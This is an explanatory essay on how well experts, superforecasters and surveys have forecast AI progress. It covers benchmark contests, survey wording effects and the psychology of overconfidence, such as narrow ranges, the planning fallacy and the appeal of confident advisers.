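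The contest does not prove that AI experts are worse forecasters than everyone else, though people often cite it as proof. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underestimated progress "even more" than the forecasters did. Steinhardt suspected this in 2022, but his evidence was hallway conversations. When he compared formal forecasts a year later, he ranked AI experts above superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the later ranking but adds that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. Nobody can know that, because apart from Steinhardt's published reactions, there were no formal forecasts by such researchers from the first year to compare.

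### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts Steinhardt compared had taken part in a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute took 169 experts and superforecasters through four stages, in which they made forecasts, exchanged reasons and revised their answers. It rewarded them for their own accuracy and for persuasive arguments that made others more accurate.

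By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
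| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad question was the worst miss for both groups. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast got a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast got 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, but all four outcomes were surprising in the same direction. Here too, though, one mistake about language models could explain all the misses.

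Steinhardt also noted that in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. The best score passed 55% a year early. Many of them had apparently not heard of Minerva when they answered, and they raised their forecasts considerably in the later stage.

The AI experts' final forecasts had better medians than the superforecasters' but narrower ranges. The experts' ranges implied a 5% chance that the 2024 scores would exceed them. In August 2023, Metaculus users, who had almost a year's more information, put that chance at about 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. For the superforecasters' ranges, they put it at 25% and 50%. Both groups' ranges therefore looked too narrow. Steinhardt blamed lack of practice, since most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

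The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. So general pessimism about technology can't explain why the forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

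Across all the questions, the typical forecaster in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecaster, but it still did not beat the trend. The institute also found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100, so short-term accuracy is poor evidence about whose long-term views to trust.

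Some questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Different wording, different century

Benchmark contests cover only a few years. For longer forecasts, the largest source is a series of AI Impacts surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

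*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, which reached 352 researchers in 2016. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years, or by about 2061. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forecast was 37 years, so the date had barely changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that in a survey one year later, the date moved 13 years closer, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys.

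A forecast date that moves 13 years in one year may be a sign of overconfidence, but it isn't proof. The researchers' combined forecast in 2023 was widely spread, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. People who are uncertain should change their forecasts when they learn something surprising.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In the 2023 survey, some researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and theirs gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates were 69 years apart. In the 2022 survey, the gap was more than a century.

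AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking more pessimistic people about occupations. Perhaps people thought of translating a page when they read "task" and of a surgeon or a priest when they read "occupation". Some may have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, although the survey asked only what would be feasible. A researcher's answer may therefore depend on how the question is worded, and few people would think to widen their range to allow for that.

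The form of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and asked others how likely it was by a fixed year, such as twenty years ahead. Both forms should give the same curve, but people asked about fixed years tended to give answers that implied later dates. A forecast quoted from one form of one question therefore partly reflects how the question was asked.

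The surveys also included questions about narrower milestones, partly so that people could check the forecasts later. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would get good marks by 2026. Students were handing in essays by ChatGPT in the winter of 2022, so that forecast was probably about three years too late. In 2023 the researchers thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028.

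Averages also hide large disagreements within the profession. In 2016, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 30 years away among researchers from Asia and 74 among those from North America. As with Armstrong and Sotala's dates, the gap alone doesn't show that either group was too sure.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters'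 was 2047.

### Recent forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders expected powerful AI much sooner. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in early 2025 that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that hasn't passed. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, but few people would say that it was. He was also "100%" sure that AI would eventually exceed the intelligence of all humans combined.

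The scenario *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, describes how AI that automates its own research might rapidly become much more capable than people. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the year in the title was not his best guess. If 2027 passes without such a rapid advance, that will count against the scenario but won't by itself show that Lifland was overconfident.

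Epoch AI reported on a better test of people who expect rapid progress. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The definition included physical work, so an easier question doesn't explain why they chose earlier dates than the institute's panel.

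| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
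| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the ones for 2022. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and too low on computer security and revenue. Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The harder part was predicting the further rise of 16 points.

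Participants did less well on questions about risk. The median forecast was a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk in computer security, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone.

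In the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. A year of accurate forecasts therefore didn't help settle which group was closer to the right date.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer she decided that the forecast had failed, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence.

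People have also disagreed about how soon AI will match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, published in October 2025, reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Nine months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own test of predictions about real events. If that is right, Silver's estimate was much too long.

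Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. It points out that the institute collected the superforecasters' answers only once, in 2024, and used statistics to compare them with AI answers to later questions. That comparison gets less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the objection is sound. A new contest in which superforecasters and AI answer the same questions would settle the matter.

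### Why benchmark scores outrun forecasts while practical use lags

A benchmark record is the best result anyone has achieved with any system, so when many teams are trying different methods, one success is enough to raise it. In 2022 Steinhardt listed possible ways to improve on the MATH benchmark, such as bigger models and better training examples, and found it easy to imagine a gain of about 14 points from some of them. The actual gain was 18 points, because most of the improvements happened, along with one he had forgotten, training on more data.

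Progress on a benchmark can also be slow for years and then very fast. Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that this led many people to think high scores were years away. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% before the end of 2024. When problems take several steps, a model that is weak at even one step gets almost every problem wrong, so its score can stay near zero while its skills improve.

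By the same arithmetic, an AI system with a high score may not be much use to an employer. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the system does each one correctly 95% of the time. If nobody catches the errors, it finishes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A four-point improvement on a benchmark could therefore turn a system that needs constant checking into one that people can mostly leave alone.

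Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench come with clear feedback and rarely involve doing several tasks at once, whereas real AI research may involve millions of lines of existing code. Developers also concentrate on well-known benchmarks, so their systems can improve faster on those than on work that no benchmark covers.

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded them publicly every January since. Many give only the earliest date by which he thinks something could happen. For example, he expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. That forecast could be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be confirmed until 2048. Readers can use his dates to check whether he was too pessimistic, but they can't tell whether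 he was calibrated because he doesn't attach probabilities.

Brooks is fond of Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The law fits Edmund Berkeley's 1949 hopes for translating machines well, and the climate forecasts fit its first half. Benchmark forecasts since 2021 mostly don't fit the law, because people underestimated progress only a year or two ahead.

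The three companies' revenue doesn't fit the law either, since it was almost twice what the survey's participants expected. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains part of the gap. But even if the correct figure of about $6.4 billion had tripled, the growth the bolder participants expected, revenue would have reached only $19 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. This also complicates the idea that practical use always lags, as in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that AI models become impressive as quickly as the optimists predict, but useful only as quickly as the sceptics predict.

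## Which errors of reasoning make experts too sure of their dates?

Arthur Samuel expected people to be conversing with computers by 1984, which was far too early. The forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest didn't expect a score above 50% on the MATH benchmark until 2025, which was three years too late. An explanation of overconfidence about AI has to account for dates that are too early and dates that are too late. Psychologists have found several errors of reasoning that might help explain both, mostly by giving students quizzes or asking them to plan their coursework. For most of these errors, nobody has measured whether AI researchers make them about AI.

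### Ranges that are too narrow

The classic experiments on overprecision, or giving ranges that are too narrow, come from Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), which had circulated as a draft since 1969. They asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, to estimate quantities they didn't know. For each quantity, the students gave a range, judging that the truth had a 1% chance of falling below it and a 1% chance of falling above it. The truth should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time.

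Asking people for ranges they were more certain of hardly helped. A second group gave ranges that were supposed to miss the true value one time in 500, but they missed it 40% of the time. Another group gave the minimum and maximum possible values, and the true value still fell outside that range 47% of the time.

Lack of information doesn't explain these misses. In 1973 Brown gave 31 people years of past figures along with each question. Before estimating the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they saw its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. The ranges they were supposed to be 98% sure of still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

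People also fail to widen their ranges enough for events further away. In 1974, Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students run a simulated factory and forecast events up to three days ahead, a far shorter span than the decades AI forecasters work with. Ranges that were supposed to contain the right answer 98% of the time missed it 7% of the time at one day and 32% of the time at three days.

Expertise doesn't prevent overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared 43 information-technology professionals, from companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. For each of 40 quantities, participants gave a range they were meant to be 90% sure contained the true value. Half the quantities were about the computer industry and half about the university, so each group was the expert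 on one half. The ranges contained the true value only about 40% of the time. On questions that asked for a percentage, experts' ranges were closer to the true value but also narrower, so they contained it only slightly more often than novices' ranges did (44% against 41%). On questions about numbers or amounts of money, experts did slightly better than novices, at 43% against 36%. Other students, asked to guess the results for the percentage questions, expected the experts' ranges to contain the true value about 75% of the time.

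McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people care about being informative as well as being right. An estimate that a house is worth between $200,000 and $800,000 is almost certainly right but doesn't help a buyer. A range of $480,000 to $520,000 is more useful, and many people would still prefer it if the house sold for $525,000, even though it would be wrong. Similarly, an AI researcher who honestly answers "some time between next year and 2150" is likely to be right, but the range is too wide to be useful.

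The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resembled the computer professionals. Their median forecasts for AI were closer to the truth than the superforecasters', but their ranges were narrower. In Steinhardt's contest, too, outcomes fell outside the forecasters' ranges far more often than those ranges implied. Forecasts of AI therefore provide better direct evidence for narrow ranges than for any other error, although that evidence comes from a few benchmark scores forecast no more than two years ahead. Nobody can check whether experts' ranges for human-level AI are too narrow, because the outcome isn't known and most forecasters never gave a range.

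Training reduces overconfidence somewhat. Alpert and Raiffa showed students how badly they had done and urged them to set their extreme values further apart. Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in another. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that calibration training carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so a researcher who practises on geography questions may be no better calibrated about AI.

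Asking people how probable given values are, instead of asking them for a range, may help more. In 1975 Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards tried each method with a different group. The true value fell outside the first group's 98% ranges 34% of the time, and outside ranges calculated from the other group's probabilities 5% of the time. The given values may explain some of the improvement, since people could guess that the truth lay somewhere among them. AI Impacts' questions about fixed years work in much the same way, but we won't know for decades whether the answers are better calibrated.

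Readers can also widen a range themselves. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that holds the truth only 40% of the time needs to be about three times as wide. In 1959, I. J. Good estimated that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives 1972 to 1989. If he meant this as a 90% range and was as overprecise as the people in the 2008 experiment, he should have multiplied and divided by about 3.6, which gives 1965 to 2030. That range includes today's language models, if they count as useful artificial brains. The correction is only rough, though. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that telling everyone to spread out their ranges wasn't good enough, because the errors varied so much between people and between questions.

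### Planning from the inside

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who named it in 1979, attributed it to the information people use. A planner can take an inside view, by working through the steps needed to finish the project, or an outside view, by finding out how long similar projects took. Most people take the inside view, and because they can't foresee every illness, broken machine and bad idea that will delay them, they allow too little time.

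Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their final semester when they would hand in their theses. Each student gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible.

| Forecast | Average | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
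| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average to finish, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only about 38% finished between their best-case and worst-case dates, so they were too sure of their dates as well as too optimistic. Still, students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so anyone who knew about the bias could have made a decent forecast by adding three weeks to each guess.

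In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about possible problems. Most could remember a project that had run late, but they blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific than the ones they gave for a friend's late project. A student who blames her last delay on a broken computer, for example, sees no reason to expect another delay.

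Buehler and colleagues then tested a correction on 123 students who had a one-hour computer exercise to do within one or two weeks. Of the students who got no help, 29% finished by the time they predicted. A second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and 38% finished by their predicted time, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0 days, and 60% finished by their predicted time.

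Predictions were wrong by about two days in every group, but in the last group some were too early and others too late. A forecaster who has corrected a date for optimism therefore shouldn't also narrow the range around it.

*Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Several AI forecasts show it too, such as Samuel's plan to build a computer in a few months and Hugo de Garis's early hopes for his artificial brain, but both men were forecasting their own work. Someone who answers a survey about when anybody will build human-level AI usually isn't planning to build it, and Buehler and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked outside observers about other people's work. The observers predicted that others would finish the computer exercise later than they did.

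The formal version of the correction is reference-class forecasting. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes it, a planner collects similar past projects, works out how their costs or durations were spread, and compares the new project with them. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have applied a simplified version, using the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects. The method is good for projects such as bridges, but *Planning Fallacy* recommends it for work that is "broadly similar" to a class of earlier projects, and human-level AI is hard to match with any such class.

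The choice of reference class can decide the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who grouped AI with processor speed, disk size and network capacity, and concluded that it would grow exponentially as they had. When Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI, he also took an outside view rather than looking only at a plan, according to *AI prediction case study 2*, but he expected AI to stall. Reference classes are more useful for narrower forecasts, such as when a particular laboratory will finish its next robot, because its earlier robot projects can be used for comparison.

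### Multiplying the requirements

Forecasters can also become overconfident by judging each part of a plan sensibly but forgetting that all the parts have to work. Suppose a machine requires seven independent advances, each with a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance of having all seven by then is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so a forecaster who is 90% sure of the machine because each advance looks 90% likely is very overconfident. To be 90% sure of the machine, the forecaster would need to be about 98.5% sure of each advance.

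There is good evidence that people combine probabilities badly. Two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone, a principle called the conjunction rule. *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) found that both lay people and experts systematically break it. Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, even though each detail is one more thing that could turn out false. But breaking the rule is a different error from overestimating the chance of seven successes in a row, and the experiments weren't about AI dates, so the link to AI forecasters is an inference.

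Experts can be too sure of a forecast when they overlook how many conditions it depends on, and James Martin's forecast of widespread neuroprocessors is a plausible example. For it to come true, engineers had to fit 100 million neurons into a device, manufacturers had to sell it cheaply, many people had to want it, and ordinary processors had to be a poor substitute. If each condition had an 80% chance and they were independent, the forecast had a 41% chance of coming true. The 80% is invented, but the example shows how a forecast can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each condition looks likely.

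The chance that several advances all happen by a given date depends on how they are related. If seven advances each have a 90% chance, multiplying gives about a 48% chance of getting all seven when they are independent, but the chance is 90% if they always succeed or fail together.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The advances are independent | 48% |
| The field is equally likely to be easy (98% for each advance) or hard (82%) | 56% |
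| The advances all succeed or all fail together | 90% |
| The advances are independent, but a second, equally long and independent route also works | 73% |

Successes at different steps in AI research are probably correlated, because cheaper computing or a better training method helps with many problems at once. Researchers can also get round a requirement that seemed essential, as when language models removed the need to type in everyday knowledge.

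Sceptics can be overconfident too if they assume that a technology's requirements are independent and that there is no other way to achieve it. Twenty independent requirements with a 90% chance each give only a 12% chance of success, so anyone can make a technology look hopeless by listing enough of them. A better forecast estimates each step's chance given that the earlier steps have succeeded, and leaves some probability for routes nobody has thought of, though that probability is a guess.

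### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala separate AI forecasts that depend on "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from those that depend on insight, meaning an unexpected idea that opens up the field. People can predict how long grind will take fairly well, because the work of thousands of engineers averages out to a steady trend such as Moore's law. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, tend to come out late but not extremely late.

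The timing of insights is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. Armstrong and Sotala point out that if AI needs new ideas, forecasters don't even know what those ideas are.

A project's length is harder to predict when it depends on a single insight than when it consists of many separate tasks. Suppose a project has 20 separate tasks, done one after another, that each take a year on average, with a standard deviation of six months. Some will run long and others short, so the whole project has a 90% chance of taking between about 16 and 24 years. If the project instead needs a single insight, which has the same small chance of arriving every year and takes 20 years on average, the 90% range is about 1 to 60 years.

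In this model, if the insight hasn't come after ten years, the average remaining wait is still 20 years. Someone who believed the model could truthfully say "twenty years" whenever asked, which is one innocent explanation for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. In practice, though, a decade of failure should make a forecaster suspect that the insight is harder to find than she thought.

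A common mistake is to estimate how long the steady work will take without accounting for the new insights that may be needed. Armstrong and Sotala describe a class of "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts, in which AI arrives when computers match some key property of the brain. These forecasts are reasonable only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary, and many forecasters don't show this. The distinction between steady work and insight would explain why Samuel's forecasts for 1984 were right about hardware and wrong about conversation.

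It is hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs new insight or only steady work. Armstrong and Sotala thought that whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, was one of the few routes to AI for which anyone had argued convincingly that steady work would be enough. But researchers had trouble simulating even a roundworm from its wiring map, which is a reason to doubt that argument. Experts can also make the opposite mistake, since some problems that seemed to need new insight turned out to need more computing power.

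Even someone who is sure that AI needs an insight can't conclude that the insight is far off. If the average wait is 20 years, there is about a 39% chance that it arrives within ten.

No experiment has compared AI researchers' forecasts of advances that need only sustained work with their forecasts of advances that need new ideas. Samuel's record comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it covers only one person's forecasts.

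### First steps and single performances

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were especially prone to what he called the first-step fallacy. Once they got a program to do a simple version of a task, they assumed that more of the same work would lead to the full ability. He compared this to claiming that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

Brooks made a similar observation in 1988 about factory robots. Six or eight years earlier, start-up companies had expected robots to revolutionise manufacturing. The robots worked in demonstrations, but these left out much of what a factory needs. Programming the robots was difficult, they weren't flexible enough to fit into the rest of the production line, and the whole system required a lot of capital. Robots proved useful, but less so than the companies had promised in their business plans.

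Chess shows how early success can mislead forecasters. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every possible sequence of moves needs about 30 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each extra move takes more than seven years. Programmers found ways to skip most of the sequences, which shortened the wait considerably. In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast a computer champion within ten years. A few programs could already play rudimentary chess, but that gave no indication of how quickly the computing needed would grow.

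One weakness of Dreyfus's argument is that some first steps do lead to the goal. Chess programs eventually beat the world champion largely by searching faster and further. NetTalk, a pronunciation network from the 1980s, belongs to the same family of methods as today's language models. Neither one success nor one critic's conviction can show whether a method will keep working. A better test is to improve a system several times and measure how many more resources each improvement requires, as researchers did when they found scaling laws for language models.

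Brooks has also described how people overestimate a machine after watching a single impressive performance. A person who can do one difficult thing can usually do many related things, and people wrongly assume the same of machines. Anyone who could beat Garry Kasparov at chess could learn checkers in an afternoon and explain the rules to a child, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Several of AI's founders had made this inference about chess. By that reasoning, human-level AI would arrive at about the same time as a computer chess champion.

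Understanding how a program works may stop people from inferring too much from one success. Brooks recalls explaining an AI method in detail to a group from industry. The group's technical leader, who hadn't come across AI before, eventually exclaimed, "But that's not intelligence!", because Brooks was only writing a program to solve the problem. Such understanding can also make people too sceptical. Someone who knows that a language model only predicts the next piece of a text may be too sure that it will never prove a theorem. A machine's failure on a question that a child could answer is, like a single success, poor evidence about everything else it can do.

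The evidence for both errors consists of historical cases picked by critics who already thought the errors were common. It would be easy enough to design an experiment in which researchers watch a demonstration, forecast how the system would do on related tasks, and give a probability for each forecast.

### Why some dates were early and others late

Experts tend to set their dates too early when they plan from the details of their own project rather than from how long similar projects took, or when they don't multiply together the chances of each step succeeding. They also do so when they schedule a discovery as if it were routine work, or read too much into a first step or a single performance. These errors explain the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s well, but they can't by themselves explain why forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected so little of language models.

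People who forecast AI benchmarks are mostly watching other people's work, so perhaps they make the same mistake as the outside observers of the computer exercise, who guessed too late. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is evidence against this explanation. Its forecasters were also outsiders to most of the climate technology they were asked about, but their forecasts for it were far too optimistic.

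The number of routes to success fits both results better. A benchmark record rises if any one team finds a method that works, so forecasters who think about the methods they know will underestimate the chance that one will succeed. Removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale takes a working machine, a site, cheap energy and someone willing to pay, so forecasters who find each of these likely will overestimate the chance of getting all of them. This explanation is a guess made after the results were known, and it rests on very little evidence, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of the AI surprises.

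A range that is too narrow can miss the truth on either side, so if narrow ranges were the whole explanation, forecasts that were too early and too late should be about equally common in any one period. Instead, the founders' forecasts for chess and conversation were too early, and the large misses of 2022 were too late. Forecasters in each period seem to have put their narrow ranges around a similar guess about the pace of progress. Simon and his colleagues based theirs on a handful of programs that had improved quickly, and Steinhardt's forecasters in 2021 were looking at a MATH record of about 7%.

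## Do incentives and press attention favour confident forecasts?

Confident forecasts may be more likely to reach the public. People who feel sure may be more willing to name a date, and reporters may prefer to print "by 2030" rather than "probably some time this century". Forecasters may also claim more certainty than they feel because it brings them clients, funding or attention.

Published forecasts can be more overconfident than those of the profession as a whole, even if nobody exaggerates. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 researchers are calibrated, so their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, while the other 20 give 90% ranges that contain it only 40% of the time. Across the profession, 80% of the ranges contain the truth. If half of the overconfident researchers publish a forecast but only one in twenty of the others does, 14 forecasts appear, and about 54% of their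 ranges contain the truth. If reporters quote the overconfident researchers twice as often as the others, the figure among quoted forecasts falls to 48%, and people who know the profession only from newspapers would badly misjudge it.

Detecting each effect would take different evidence. A survey of randomly chosen researchers could show whether confident people volunteer forecasts more often, by comparing those who had published forecasts with those who hadn't. Comparing full interviews with the printed articles would show whether reporters pick the surest statements. If people exaggerate, they should sound surer in public than they do anonymously. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their colleagues, but any of the three effects could explain this.

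### Do listeners prefer confident advisers?

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, both advisers were right about roughly the same number of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students still preferred to hire the overconfident one. They also thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic.

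The advisers were right equally often, but they weren't equally useful. If both were right 70% of the time, one who always said 70% would have an average Brier score of 0.21, while one who always said 95% would score about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

Confidence impresses people less when they can see an adviser's mistakes. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either very confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30%). For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the advisers who were right, but participants gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. In a second study, participants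 either couldn't find out how accurate the adviser was or had to pay to find out. Confident advisers were then persuasive whether or not they were right, and the more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in paying to see how accurate the adviser had been.

Forecasts of human-level AI are made in conditions much more like those in the second study. Participants in the first study spotted a bad guess almost at once, but someone who predicts human-level AI for 2045 can keep sounding sure for nearly twenty years.

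People don't seem to mind advice that includes a measure of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. Participants then saw the best guess of an adviser or a statistical model, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically reliable. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes earlier experiments by the same researchers, in which people thought less of advisers who lacked confidence but not of advice that included a probability or a range.

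An AI researcher could therefore probably say "2045, with a 75% chance of 2032 to 2080" without losing listeners. But most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants were choosing between an adviser's forecast and their own, whereas Price and Stone's students were choosing between two advisers, like a reporter with room for only one quotation. Gaertig and Simmons also took their ranges from real data. Their results show that a sensible range doesn't put listeners off, but not that listeners would choose it over a rival's narrower one.

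The audience may matter too. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. However, Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoyed thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. These findings give little reason to expect that a thoughtful audience will recognise false certainty.

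### Competition for clients

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) tested what happens when advisers have to sell their advice. A 2009 New Scientist article, reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, appears to describe the same research. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. In Ariely's example, an adviser might put a 70% chance on 170 to 179 pounds and spread the rest over other weights. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

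The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When each buyer had only one adviser and just decided whether to buy, the answers stopped becoming more precise. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident even without rivals and that overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. They blamed the customers, who they said were "getting what they paid for".

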